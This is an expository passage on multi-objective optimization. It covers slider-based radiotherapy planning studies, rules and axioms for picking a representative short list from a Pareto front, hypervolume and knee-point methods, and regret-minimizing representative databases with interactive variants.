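With very few sliders, a program can compute a separate plan for every slider position instead of blending plans. The planning software for the Gamma Knife, a machine that focuses many beams on a small target in the brain, has two sliders, one for the dose to healthy tissue and one for treatment time. The planner has to rerun the optimizer after each change, and planning often has to fit between the scan and the treatment on the same day.

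In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, Da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) computed plans for 21 positions of each of two sliders, or 441 combinations. The four objectives are to cover the target, keep the full dose inside it, limit the lower dose around it and finish quickly. In 20 test cases, computing all 441 plans on a single graphics processor took between 3 and 110 seconds, while a standard solver took up to 14 hours to compute 81 plans.

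A planner can then move between finished plans without waiting, but the method depends on having only two sliders. Ten sliders with 21 positions each would give about 17 trillion combinations.

### Comparisons with ordinary planning

Craft and Richter cite a 2012 comparison by Craft, Hong and colleagues, and an earlier one on pancreatic cancer, as evidence that exploring the front shortens planning and gives better plans in selected cases. Newer studies generally also find that planning takes less time, but their results on plan quality are harder to interpret.

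The largest time saving was in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans*, a study of 20 head and neck patients. Three novices with no experience of intensity-modulated planning used sliders to make the plans. They averaged 43 minutes of hands-on time per plan, compared with about 205 minutes for the ordinary plans. The mean dose to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumour was 23.0 Gy in the novices' plans and 28.1 Gy in the ordinary plans, and the estimated risk of a dry mouth was about 8 percentage points lower. The novices and the ordinary planners used different software, so the sliders may not account for the whole difference.

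Rolland and colleagues had one person make all the plans for ten head and neck patients in the same software. The slider plans gave lower doses to the salivary glands, spinal cord, larynx and mouth. The ordinary plans covered the tumour better and more evenly, although most of the differences were small. Neither set of plans dominated the other, so the differences partly reflect a different choice of trade-off.

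The same is true of Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*. They replanned treatment for ten patients with throat cancer to protect the muscles used for swallowing. The mean dose to these muscles, the larynx and one salivary gland fell by 2.0 to 3.9 Gy, but the dose followed the shape of the target regions less closely. Only seven of the slider plans met the coverage goal for the region with the lowest prescribed dose, compared with all ten ordinary plans. The study left out patients whose ordinary plans already met the limits for the throat muscles, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

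Howard and colleagues included 15 objectives, but the planner used only nine of the sliders. Exploring the front took about 27 minutes. The planner followed a fixed order of priority, starting with the spinal cord and brainstem, then the main tumour regions and the throat muscles, and finally the remaining organs. A person can work through nine sliders this way without considering every trade-off among them.

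### Letting physicians choose

In many clinics, a planner moves the sliders and the physician only approves the result. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) gave the sliders to physicians, who are trained to weigh the medical consequences. The study covered 22 previously treated patients, 12 with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. Specialist planners had also used slider software to make the original plans, so the study tested who should move the sliders, not whether sliders are better than ordinary planning.

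Physicians took an average of 10 minutes for a prostate case, with about nine sliders, and 16 minutes for a brain case, with about 15 sliders. Müller and colleagues estimate that this saves the planner up to 20 minutes for a prostate case and up to 55 minutes for a brain case. Physicians spent about as long as usual on prostate cases and roughly 30% less time on brain cases. These savings are rough because the times for the usual process came partly from interviews with staff.

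The physicians' choices differed from the planners'. In the prostate cases, the physicians accepted slightly lower coverage of the outer target region to get less high-dose radiation to the bladder and rectum. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had not made any of the plans, also judged the prostate cases.

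| Judge | Cases | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the planner's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician who made the plan | 12 brain | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Physician who made the plan | 10 prostate | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second physician | 10 prostate | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Physicians preferred the planner's version in 12 of 22 cases and their own in 5. The differences were not statistically significant, most preferences were slight, and the physicians considered every plan acceptable. Still, the results provide no evidence that physicians reliably reach their preferred plan by moving the sliders themselves. In one brain case, the physician would have liked the average of the two plans.

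Physicians did seem to learn from the process. Müller and colleagues report that the physicians understood the planning situations better afterwards. During planning, physicians made remarks such as "that was a good deal" as one dose fell and another rose.

### Where blending fails

Some common medical goals are not convex. One example is the rule that less than 10% of the stomach may receive 40 Gy or more. Suppose one plan gives 50 Gy to 8% of the stomach on the left and 35 Gy to another 8% on the right, and a second plan does the reverse. Both plans satisfy the rule, but an equal blend gives both areas 42.5 Gy, so 16% of the stomach receives more than 40 Gy. Craft thinks this rarely matters in practice. With a pancreatic tumour, for example, the part of the stomach with the highest dose is nearly always the part closest to the tumour, whichever plan the physician picks.

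The treatment machine creates further problems. Two plans with five beam angles each can produce a blend with ten, which takes longer to deliver. The machine also shapes each beam with movable metal leaves, so it can only approximate the smooth pattern of beamlet strengths that the optimizer produces. After the physician chooses an idealized plan, the software converts it into a series of leaf positions called *segments*, and this conversion changes the doses. In Howard and colleagues' ten cases, it changed mean doses by at most 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by at most 1.8 Gy. Craft and Richter say the loss in plan quality tends to be larger when the dose has to bend sharply around an organ. The physician may then have to start again, although the sliders were meant to prevent this.

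One solution is to convert each plan into segments before blending, but a blend of 11 plans with 50 segments each could have 550 segments. Craft and Richter tested this on a patient with a brain tumour, using 11 objectives and 22 computed plans. They simulated 12,000 slider positions, and 94% of the resulting blends used five plans or fewer. Keeping only the three plans with the largest shares limits the total to 150 segments, and it usually changed the scores by less than 5% of their range on average. But 150 segments are still too many if 50 are enough for a good plan. They measured the loss against blends of the same 22 plans, so the test doesn't show how far those blends were from the true front.

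Repeated runs can also produce different fronts. For one patient, Howard and colleagues generated the set of plans ten times from the same starting plan and settings, and got different results when they checked whether the dose limits for the throat muscles were achievable. When a limit appears out of reach, a physician therefore can't be sure that it is, because the computed set may be missing a plan that meets it.

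### What the constraints remove beforehand

Physicians explore only the part of the front that satisfies the hard constraints. In Craft and Richter's brain case, every cube of the visible tumour had to receive at least 59.4 Gy, and no cube of the brainstem could receive more than 60 Gy. The physician could not use the sliders to reach a plan outside these limits, even one that would have spared the patient's sight.

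Craft advises using constraints only for non-negotiable requirements. Constraints that are too loose make the front so large that representing it takes too many plans, while no plan can satisfy constraints that are too strict. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of stomach cancer, the planners relaxed the limits on some organs when no plan met them all. The low counts of 40 to 75 plans therefore apply to fronts that planners have already narrowed with constraints.

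In *Trade-off bounds and their effect in multi-criteria IMRT planning*, Serna, Monz and colleagues (2009) suggest another way to trim the front, which is to leave out any plan that is insignificantly better than another on one objective and much worse on a second. Dominance alone would keep both plans. The rule removes plans that hardly any physician would choose, but someone has to decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter.

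The choice of objectives also limits what the sliders can do. Craft notes that planners can spend hours trying to remove a *hot spot*, a small area with too high a dose, because the software has only one or two objectives for each organ and none for that spot. He suggests researchers could treat the dose to every cube as a separate objective, giving a front with about a million dimensions. Neighbouring cubes receive similar doses, so many of these objectives would be highly correlated. Craft leaves open whether a program should compute such a front in advance or calculate each new plan only when the planner asks for a change.

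## Choosing a short list from a known front

Some options, such as flats, can't be blended the way software blends radiotherapy plans. In these cases, an analyst who has computed a large front can pick a fixed number of options from it, a *short list*, and show the overseer only those. The analyst doesn't yet know what the overseer prefers, so the list has to represent the whole front.

In *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, Niclas Boehmer and Maximilian Wittmann compare three rules for choosing the list. They treat the task as a committee election in which the options are the candidates and each objective is a voter who scores them.

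### Three rules

The distance between two options x and y is the sum of the differences in their scores, ‖x − y‖ = |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₘ − yₘ|. If F is the front and S is the short list, the rules are:

- *Uniformity* is the smallest distance between two options on the list, and larger is better. The rule maximizes min ‖x − y‖ over all pairs x, y in S.
- *Coverage* is the largest distance from any option on the front to its nearest option on the list, and smaller is better. The rule minimizes the maximum, over all a in F, of min ‖a − s‖ over s in S.
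- *Directed coverage* works like coverage but counts only what a person loses by taking s instead of a. It replaces ‖a − s‖ with the sum of max(aᵢ − sᵢ, 0) over all objectives.

Flats A, B and C from the first section score (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9) on size and quiet. Suppose the tenant has time to see two of them.

| List | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 7 | 3 |
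| A and C | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| B and C | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Uniformity is highest for A and C because they are furthest apart. Coverage is the same for every list, because the missing flat is always 7 points from the nearest one shown. Directed coverage is better for a list with B, because a tenant who would prefer C but takes B loses 3 points of quiet, while one who would prefer B but has to take A loses 4.

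Boehmer and Wittmann illustrate the difference between the two kinds of coverage with an even smaller example. Two options score (1, 0) and (0, ε), where ε is a tiny number such as 0.01, and the list has room for one. The distance between them is 1 + ε in both directions, so coverage favors neither. But someone who wanted (1, 0) and is shown (0, ε) loses a full point, while someone who wanted (0, ε) and is shown (1, 0) loses only ε. Directed coverage therefore selects (1, 0).

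### Five axioms

Boehmer and Wittmann checked the rules against five axioms, or conditions that one might want a rule to meet:

- *Monotonicity*: an option on the list stays there if its scores improve.
- *Split-proofness*: replacing an option with two almost identical versions never puts both on the list, and doesn't otherwise change it.
- *Extremism monotonicity*: if a listed option has the highest or lowest score on some objective, it stays on the list when that score becomes more extreme.
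- *Standout consistency*: the list includes any option whose smallest lead over a rival is larger than the largest lead any rival has over it. A lead is the total number of points by which one option beats another, counting only the objectives on which it wins.
- *Outlier consistency*: a list of two or more includes any option that is further from all the others than they are from each other.

| Axiom | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
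|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | No | No | Yes |
| Split-proofness | Yes | No | No |
| Extremism monotonicity | Yes | No | No |
| Standout consistency | No | No | Yes |
| Outlier consistency | No | Yes | No |

Each of the five axioms holds for exactly one of the three rules, so an analyst who picks any one rule gives up at least three axioms. Boehmer and Wittmann consider monotonicity and split-proofness broadly desirable, and think the value of the other three depends on what the list is for.

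Suppose four options score (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 20), and the list has room for three. Any three of them include two that are only 2 points apart, so every list has a uniformity of 2. A rule based on uniformity therefore permits a list without the last option, and an overseer who saw that list would conclude that nothing scores above zero on the fourth objective. Directed coverage would include the option, because someone could lose 20 points without it. But directed coverage can omit an outlier that is merely bad. If the options are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −10) and the list has room for two, it can leave out the last one, since nobody loses more than a point.

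Choosing a list by coverage can waste places on near-duplicates. Suppose four options lie at the corners of a square and two almost identical options lie near the middle, shifted slightly towards opposite sides. The best list of two consists of the middle pair, because each is slightly closer to the two corners on its side. The overseer then sees practically the same option twice. Directed coverage has the same weakness.

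### Better options that drop off the list

Under uniformity and coverage, improving an option can remove it from the list. The following examples are variants of Boehmer and Wittmann's. Three flats have these scores on size, quiet and light:

- J: (7, 4, 4)
- K: (4, 7, 4)
- L: (6, 5, 5)

If the tenant will see only one flat, coverage selects L, which is at most 5 points from the others. Suppose L's landlord then puts in larger windows, which raises its light score from 5 to 7. L is now better for any tenant who values light, and no worse for anyone else. But it is now 7 points from K, while J is at most 6 points from either of the other flats, so coverage selects J instead.

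For uniformity, suppose M, a flat on a busy road that scores (4, 1, 5), replaces L. M is 7 points from both J and K, which are only 6 points apart, so the best list of two includes M. If double glazing raises M's quiet score from 1 to 4, M is 4 points from each of the others, and the best list becomes J and K.

Both cases arise because distance measures how different two options are, regardless of which is better. Improving an option can therefore make it less distinctive or a worse stand-in for the rest. With directed coverage, improving an option does not increase the loss when it stands in for another, or reduce the loss when another stands in for it. Lists that include the improved option therefore get no worse, and lists without it get no better.

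An overseer who compares last month's list with this month's might reasonably assume that other designs have surpassed a missing one, when its engineers have improved it. The rule also gives M's landlord an incentive to remove the double glazing, since doing so could put the flat back on the list.

### Finding the best list

With two objectives, a computer can find the best list quickly under each of the three rules. The options form a single line, with size rising as quiet falls, so a program can work along it and build the best list of k options from the best lists of k − 1. Daniel Vaz and colleagues showed this for uniformity and coverage in 2015, and Boehmer and Wittmann did the same for directed coverage.

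With three or more objectives, the problem is NP-hard under all three rules. For uniformity and coverage, the proof turns a known hard problem about places on a map, such as choosing k depots so that no customer is too far from one, into a short-list problem. The two map coordinates of each place become its first two objectives, and a third objective is added that falls slightly whenever either coordinate rises. No place then dominates another, so all of them are on the front, and the distances between them hardly change. A fast method for choosing short lists would therefore also solve the map problem.

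Yes-or-no objectives make the problem easier in theory. With m of them, there are at most 2^m different sets of scores, and listing two options with the same scores never helps. For any fixed m, trying every possible list therefore takes polynomial time. In practice this can still take far too long. With ten yes-or-no objectives, a front can contain up to 252 different sets of scores, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten of them. If the number of yes-or-no objectives is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard again. Boehmer and Wittmann leave open the case where the number of objectives is fixed at three or more and each objective only ranks the options.

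NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and small problems can often be solved. In their experiments, Boehmer and Wittmann used a commercial solver to find the best lists for fronts of up to 200 options.

### How much the rules differ

The experiments used 19 fronts. Six came from ZDT, a family of artificial test problems with two objectives, and seven from DTLZ, a similar family with three. The other six, called PGMORL, consist of simulated agents that perform a simple task and are scored on two objectives. Where a front had more than 200 options, Boehmer and Wittmann kept a random 200. They computed lists with 5%, 10% and 25% of the options (10, 20 and 50 for a front of 200).

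The next table shows the averages for lists with 10% of the options. Each figure is a percentage of the best result among the three rules. For the two kinds of coverage, 200% means twice as bad as the best result.

| Fronts | Rule used | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT | Uniformity | 100% | 108% | 187% | 98% |
| ZDT | Coverage | 83% | 100% | 204% | 99% |
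| ZDT | Directed coverage | 68% | 213% | 100% | 100% |
| DTLZ | Uniformity | 100% | 125% | 158% | 99% |
| DTLZ | Coverage | 73% | 100% | 189% | 98% |
| DTLZ | Directed coverage | 59% | 189% | 100% | 100% |
| PGMORL | Uniformity | 100% | 132% | 235% | 98% |
| PGMORL | Coverage | 61% | 100% | 182% | 99% |
| PGMORL | Directed coverage | 39% | 347% | 100% | 100% |

Uniformity and coverage produce fairly similar lists, while directed coverage produces quite different ones. The most a person could lose by choosing from the list is 58% to 135% larger under uniformity or coverage than under directed coverage. But directed coverage leaves some options much farther than necessary from anything on the list, up to 3.5 times as far on the PGMORL fronts. These are mostly options with low overall scores, and the rule tends to select few of those.

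Longer lists improved both kinds of coverage, but the gains soon became small. The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show which kind of list leads people to better choices. They also used at most three objectives, few enough that a front is still easy to plot.

### Choosing the largest hypervolume

The main alternative to these rules is to select the k options that together have the largest hypervolume. For the tenant's two viewings, A with B and B with C each give a hypervolume of 42, while A with C gives 32. Like directed coverage, this rule therefore puts B on the list.

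Bringmann, Cabello and Emmerich proved in *Maximum Volume Subset Selection for Anchored Boxes* (2018) that this problem also becomes NP-hard at three objectives, although it is easy with two. In 2020, Guerreiro and colleagues knew of no general exact method for more than three objectives that avoids checking every combination of k options, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 options from 200. Bringmann and colleagues also found a method that comes within any chosen fraction of the best hypervolume, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of options. However, the constant factor in that time is so large that the method is only of theoretical interest, even for three objectives and a tolerance of 10%.

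In practice, analysts use a *greedy* method. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the option that increases the hypervolume most. The result always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible hypervolume. To see why, let V be the hypervolume of the best list of k options and G that of the greedy list so far:

1. Adding all k options from the best list to the greedy list would raise its hypervolume to at least V.
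2. The more options a list has, the less volume a new one adds. The gains from adding each of the k options separately therefore sum to at least V − G.
3. At least one of the k options must then add (V − G)/k or more, and the greedy method adds the option with the largest gain.
4. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times V, which is always less than V/e.

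The opposite approach starts with the whole front and repeatedly removes the option that contributes least. It usually works well, but *Fast Greedy Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (Chen, Ishibuchi and Shang, 2021) notes that it can produce an arbitrarily bad list. Similar results hold for another measure, which averages Chebyshev scores over all weight vectors. *Three-Objective Integral R2 Subset Selection* (2026) proves that finding the best list under this measure is NP-hard with three objectives, and that the greedy method has a guarantee.

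Hypervolume depends on the position of the corner, so the short list does too. With the corner at (0, 0), the best pair of flats includes B. If the corner moves to (−10, −10) and the flats and their scores stay the same, A and C together have a hypervolume of 312, while either pair with B has 292, so B drops out. Chen and colleagues consider average distance easier to explain to an overseer because it represents an expected loss.

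### Short lists from very large archives

Search programs can find far more than 200 options. Chen and colleagues ran NSGA-III on a car cab design problem with nine objectives and kept every non-dominated design it found. After 200 generations, it had examined about 42,000 designs, and they had kept almost 24,000.

Choosing from such an archive is often better than using the program's final population. *Benchmarking Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets in Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Shang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier results for 37 test problems. On average, about a quarter of NSGA-II's final options were worse than ones it had already found and discarded.

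Chen and colleagues made the greedy method fast enough for archives of this size. An option's contribution can only shrink as the list grows, so its last known contribution is an upper limit. The program recalculates the contribution of the option with the highest limit and, if it still exceeds the other options' limits, adds that option without recalculating the others. For the car cab, this reduced the time to pick 100 designs from 516 seconds to 21 without changing the list.

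Shang and colleagues tested ten methods on six shapes of front with 3, 5, 8 and 10 objectives. In their main results, each method had one hour to choose between 91 and 275 options from 100,000. The fast greedy method finished on every front with three or five objectives, on four of the six with eight, and on only one of the six with ten. Computing hypervolume slows it down, and a version that estimates the hypervolume instead finished in under 100 seconds every time.

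With ten objectives, the choice of rule matters much more than it did in Boehmer and Wittmann's experiments, where all the lists had similar hypervolumes. On a front shaped like part of a sphere, Shang and colleagues compared a list from the estimated greedy method with one from a clustering method, which groups similar options and takes one from each group. The clustered list had 90% of the greedy list's hypervolume with three objectives, but only 49% with ten. The greedy list's average distance from the options on the front, though, was 36% larger than the clustered list's. Reasonable purposes can call for very different lists, so an analyst has to decide what the list is for before choosing a method.

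Other methods pick the option nearest to each of several evenly spread directions, as NSGA-III does. These methods were the fastest, but on the upside-down fronts they usually picked the same option for more than one direction, which wasted some places on the list.

### Why longer lists help so little

All the rules based on distance have the same geometric limit. Moreira, Meneghini and Wanner (2025) note in *Maximum Dispersion, Maximum Concentration* that with m objectives, the front is generally a surface of m − 1 dimensions. Each option on the list represents the part of this surface within some distance r of that option, and the size of that part is proportional to r^(m−1). Halving r therefore means the list needs about 2^(m−1) times as many options to represent the same surface.

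| Objectives | Growth in the list when coverage halves | A list of 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 20 |
| 3 | 4 times | 40 |
| 5 | 16 times | 160 |
| 10 | 512 times | 5,120 |

Conversely, with ten objectives, making the list ten times as long reduces the coverage distance by only about 23%.

Results from Shang and colleagues show how coarse a list is with ten objectives. On a flat front where the scores always add up to 1, the average straight-line distance from an option to the nearest one on their best list was 0.037 for three objectives and 91 listed options. For ten objectives and 275 listed options, it was 0.136. Two random options on these fronts are typically about 0.58 apart with three objectives and 0.40 apart with ten, so the nearest listed option is about 6% as far away as a random one with three objectives, but 34% as far away with ten. By the rule above, getting from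 34% to 6% would take roughly 800 million options.

Uniformity has the same limit, because only so many options on a surface can all be far apart. Boehmer and Wittmann connect the two measures with a short argument. Suppose an analyst finds 11 options that are all at least 8 points apart. For any list of ten, two of the 11 must have the same nearest option on the list. That option is at least 4 points from one of them, so no list of ten has a coverage below 4.

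This also shows that a simple method achieves a coverage at most twice the best possible. The method starts with any option and repeatedly adds the one furthest from the list until the list is full. Its coverage is then r, the distance from the list to the furthest option left out. That option and the listed ones are all at least r apart, so no list of the same length can have a coverage below r/2.

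Directed coverage does not avoid this limit on a flat front where the scores always have the same total. Whatever one option gains over another on some objectives, it loses on the rest, so the loss is exactly half the distance between the two options. The limit is weaker when the front has fewer dimensions than its objectives allow, as with the nearly redundant objectives in radiotherapy. An analyst can also avoid it by covering only the options that someone is likely to choose, or by judging a list by how much value a chooser loses, which is the subject of the next section.

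### What the distance counts

Adding up differences assumes that a point on one objective is worth a point on any other. Suppose the tenant records size in square metres instead of points, with 10 square metres to a point. The list with B and C was as good as the one with A and B under directed coverage, but its largest loss now rises from 3 to 30, because a tenant who wanted A and takes B loses 30 square metres. Hypervolume avoids this problem because changing the unit multiplies every volume by the same number.

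Analysts usually rescale each objective by its range, but a single extreme option can stretch the range and make differences among the other options look small. Rescaling also doesn't help with overlapping objectives, such as quiet by day and quiet by night, which make every difference in quiet count twice.

Two options with similar scores can also be very different designs, such as dams on different rivers. Moreira and colleagues therefore measure uniformity between the designs themselves, while keeping their scores within a region the overseer prefers. If circumstances rule out one design, the overseer is then more likely to have a different one with similar scores. Their experiments had only two objectives. A later section describes a related approach that groups agent policies by behaviour.

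### Knee points

Some methods look for places where the front bends sharply instead of trying to represent all of it. At a *knee point*, gaining a little on any objective means losing a lot on another, so people with different priorities might settle there. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) describes a common way to find one, which is to draw a plane through the best options for each single objective and choose the option furthest beyond it. With two objectives, the plane is a line. For the flats, this line runs through A and C, where size and quiet add up to 11. B's scores add up to 12, so B is the knee point.

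This is the same as maximizing a weighted sum with weights that match the slope of the plane. The method therefore in effect sets the overseer's weights, although it appears to need no preferences.

The main objection to knee points is that they depend on how the objectives are scaled. From B, the tenant can gain 3 points of size by giving up 4 of quiet, or 3 of quiet by giving up 4 of size, so each point gained on one objective loses about 1.33 on the other. If size is measured in square metres instead, the first trade gains 30 square metres for 4 points of quiet, a loss of about 0.13 points per square metre. That loss looks small, so B no longer seems to be a knee point.

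Drawing a plane solves the problem of units, because a change of unit stretches the plane and the front together. Drawing a plane doesn't help if a scale is stretched unevenly. Suppose the tenant squares the quiet scores, because differences between quiet flats matter more than differences between noisy ones. Flats A, B and C now score (9, 4), (6, 36) and (2, 81). At a size of 6, the line from A to C is at 37, just above B's score of 36, so B has changed from a knee point to a dent, although all three flats are still on the front.

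Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp also point out that the ends of a front often have extreme trade-offs, where a tiny gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. These ends determine both the plane and the ranges that analysts use for rescaling. They propose replacing each end with the best option for that objective whose trade-offs stay within a limit. In a test with three objectives on equal scales, this removed only the extreme parts of the front. When the scales were in the ratio 1 to 3 to 9, it also removed parts worth keeping, but rescaling the objectives prevented this.

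The method needs at most two weighted-sum searches per objective, or 20 for ten objectives, so it remains practical with many objectives. But someone still has to decide which trade-offs are too extreme, and an overseer who sees only a single knee point has nothing to compare it with.

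## Short lists that limit regret

Someone choosing from a short list wants to know how much worse off they will be with its best option than with their favourite from the full set. Distance between options measures this only indirectly. Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010) formulated the choice of a short list that limits this loss as a database problem in *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*. Suppose a dealer has a database of thousands of cars, scored on objectives such as power and fuel economy. The dealer must pick k cars so that every customer finds one nearly as good as their favourite in the whole database. The dealer doesn't ask about preferences, but assumes that each customer ranks cars by a weighted sum of these scores, with no negative weights.

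### The regret ratio

If a customer's favourite in the database scores V under their weights, and the best option on the list scores v, their *regret ratio* is 1 − v/V. It is 0 if the favourite is on the list, and 0.1 if the best listed option scores 90% as much as the favourite. Nanongkai and colleagues judge a list by its *maximum regret ratio*, the largest that any weights can produce.

Flats A, B, C and D from the first section score (9, 2), (6, 6), (2, 9) and (5, 4) on size and quiet. The table gives the regret ratios for lists of two flats.

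| List | Tenant who wants only size | Tenant who weighs both equally | Tenant who wants only quiet | Maximum over all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| A and C | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| B and C | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The best list is A and C. With equal weights, B scores 6 and A and C each score 5.5, so a tenant who misses B loses only a twelfth of its score. The lists chosen by directed coverage and hypervolume in the previous section both include B.

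No tenant who uses a weighted sum ranks D first, so adding or removing D changes nobody's regret. Nanongkai and colleagues call this property *stability*. It prevents a car maker, for example, from influencing the list by filling the database with cars that nobody would choose.

### Units and zero points

The regret ratio doesn't depend on units. If the tenant records size in square metres instead of points, with 10 square metres to a point, a weight of 0.5 per point becomes 0.05 per square metre. Every flat's total stays the same, and so does the regret. The maximum regret is taken over all possible weights, so it doesn't change either, and the best list is still A and C. The same change of units altered the ranking of lists under directed coverage, because that measure uses distances, which have no weights to offset the change.

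However, the ratio does depend on where each scale starts. This matters for objectives such as rent, where less is better, because each rent is usually converted to a score by subtracting it from the highest rent in the database. If the highest is €1,000, flats at €800 and €900 score 200 and 100. A tenant who cares only about rent and sees only the €900 flat has a regret of 50%. If a landlord then adds a flat at €3,000, which this tenant would never choose, the scores become 2,200 and 2,100, and the regret drops below 5%. Xie, Wong and Lall (2019), in *An experimental survey of regret minimization query and variants*, say it is unclear whether regret still applies after such a subtraction.

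### A list with a guarantee

Nanongkai and colleagues' first algorithm, CUBE, builds a list of at most k options for m objectives:

1. For each objective except the last, add the option with the highest score on it.
2. Divide the scale of each of these m − 1 objectives into t equal intervals, from zero to the highest score. This creates t^(m−1) boxes.
3. From each box that contains any options, add the one with the highest score on the last objective.

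To keep the list within k, t is the whole part of (k − m + 1)^(1/(m−1)). CUBE then guarantees a maximum regret ratio of at most

(m − 1)/(t + m − 1)

The proof compares a customer's favourite, p, with the option s that CUBE took from the same box. On the last objective, s scores at least as high as p. On each other objective, p leads by at most one interval, which is 1/t of the highest score. Let M be the value to this customer of the best option on the list. The list includes the top option on each of the first m − 1 objectives, so the highest score on each is worth at most M. The customer therefore loses at most M/t on each of these objectives, or (m − 1)M/t in total. The favourite is worth at most M + (m − 1)M/t, and dividing the maximum loss by this value gives the formula.

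The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of cars, but it weakens quickly as objectives are added. With 100 options on the list and three objectives, t is 9 and the limit is 2/11, or about 18%. With 1,000 options and ten objectives, t is only 2 and the limit is 9/11, or about 82%. Lowering the limit to 10% with ten objectives would require t = 81, which means a list of about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ options.

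### How much better a list can be

Regret can fall faster than CUBE's formula suggests. Suppose there are two objectives and the front is a quarter circle centred on (0, 0). With ten evenly spread options, every customer has one within 4.5 degrees of their favourite point on the front, so the largest regret is 1 − cos 4.5°, or 0.3%. Twenty options halve the angle but cut the largest regret to a quarter, 0.08%. Regret falls faster than the angle because the front is tangent to a customer's line of equal utility at their favourite point, so a small step along the front barely lowers their utility.

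In *Efficient k-Regret Query Algorithm with Restriction-free Bound for any Dimensionality*, Xie, Wong and colleagues (2018) achieved this faster rate for any number of objectives. Their algorithm, SPHERE, starts with the best option on each objective. It then spreads weight vectors evenly, adds options that score well under each, and fills any remaining places greedily. For a fixed number of objectives m, its guaranteed limit on regret shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/(m−1)), compared with k^(−1/(m−1)) for CUBE. With ten objectives, halving this limit takes a list about 23 times as long with SPHERE and 512 times as long with CUBE.

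No algorithm can improve on this rate. Xie and colleagues show that for some databases, every list of k options leaves some customer with a regret of at least (1/8)(2k)^(−2/(m−1)). For a list of 1,000 options and ten objectives, this is about 2.3%.

The faster rate helps only with long lists. For 100 options and three objectives, SPHERE's formula guarantees regret of at most 40%, which is worse than CUBE's 18%, and it becomes better than CUBE's only at about 900 options. For 1,000 options and ten objectives, SPHERE's limit is 90%. An earlier method with the same rate has an even larger constant. Xie and colleagues calculate that with six objectives, that method's guarantee is meaningless for lists of fewer than about ten million options.

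### Regret on real data

Finding the best list is NP-hard for three or more objectives, so researchers test faster methods that may not find it. Nanongkai and colleagues' greedy method starts with the best option on the first objective, then repeatedly adds the option whose absence from the list causes the largest regret for any one customer. In their tests, it usually did much better than CUBE.

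The next table compares the lowest regret in several tests with CUBE's guarantee for a list of the same length. The Household figure comes from Xie and colleagues' test of SPHERE and the others from Nanongkai and colleagues.

| Data | Objectives | Options in the database | Length of list | CUBE's guarantee | Measured maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island (map positions) | 2 | 63,383 | 10 | 10% | under 1% |
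| NBA (basketball players) | 5 | 17,264 | 10 | 80% | under 1% |
| House | 6 | 127,931 | 10 | 83% | under 1% |
| Color (images) | 9 | 68,040 | 10 | 89% | 17% |
| Household (US families) | 7 | 1,048,576 | 14 | 86% | 14% |

Xie and colleagues also used 19 occupational groups' ratings of about 1,700 films, treating each group's rating as an objective. Lists of 20 to 100 films had a maximum regret below 20%.

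These results are encouraging, but real databases can have small fronts. According to Xie and colleagues' survey, only 57 of the million families in the Household data are on the front. A list of 40 can include most of them, so SPHERE's near-zero regret at that length is unsurprising. The Color data are a harder test, with 3,460 options on the front.

Regret is also harder to limit on artificial data with conflicting objectives. With six such objectives and 10,000 options, Nanongkai and colleagues' greedy method had a regret close to 25% with a list of ten and about 16% with a list of 20. They suggest that a list about twice as long as the number of objectives is enough in practice to keep regret below 20%. Their synthetic tests stopped at ten objectives, and the survey found that several methods already became slow and gave poor lists at about eight.

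If scores are close together, a list with small regret can still leave out many better options. A customer who gets 95% of the value of their favourite car may have missed hundreds they would have preferred. Some researchers therefore measure regret by rank instead of score.

### Asking a few questions

A list meant for every customer has to include options that any one customer would never consider. *Interactive regret minimization* (Nanongkai, Lall and colleagues, 2012) proposed showing a customer a few options at a time and asking which one they like best. Each answer rules out some of the weights the customer might give the objectives.

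If the program shows the tenant flats A and C and the tenant picks A, the weight on size must be at least 0.5. At every such weight B scores higher than C, so the program can discard C without asking about it again. It then shows A and B. If the tenant picks A again, the weight on size is at least 4/7 and A is the favourite. With more objectives, each comparison cuts the set of possible weight vectors with a plane, and the program keeps only the options that could still be the favourite.

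According to *Finding Favourite Tuples on Data Streams with Provably Few Comparisons* (2023), the number of questions a user must answer with the 2012 method grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. A fixed list has to grow exponentially to give the same guarantee. But the 2012 method shows users invented options, so a buyer may end up wanting a house that doesn't exist. Xie, Wong and Lall (2019), in *Strongly Truthful Interactive Regret Minimization*, developed two methods that show only real options.

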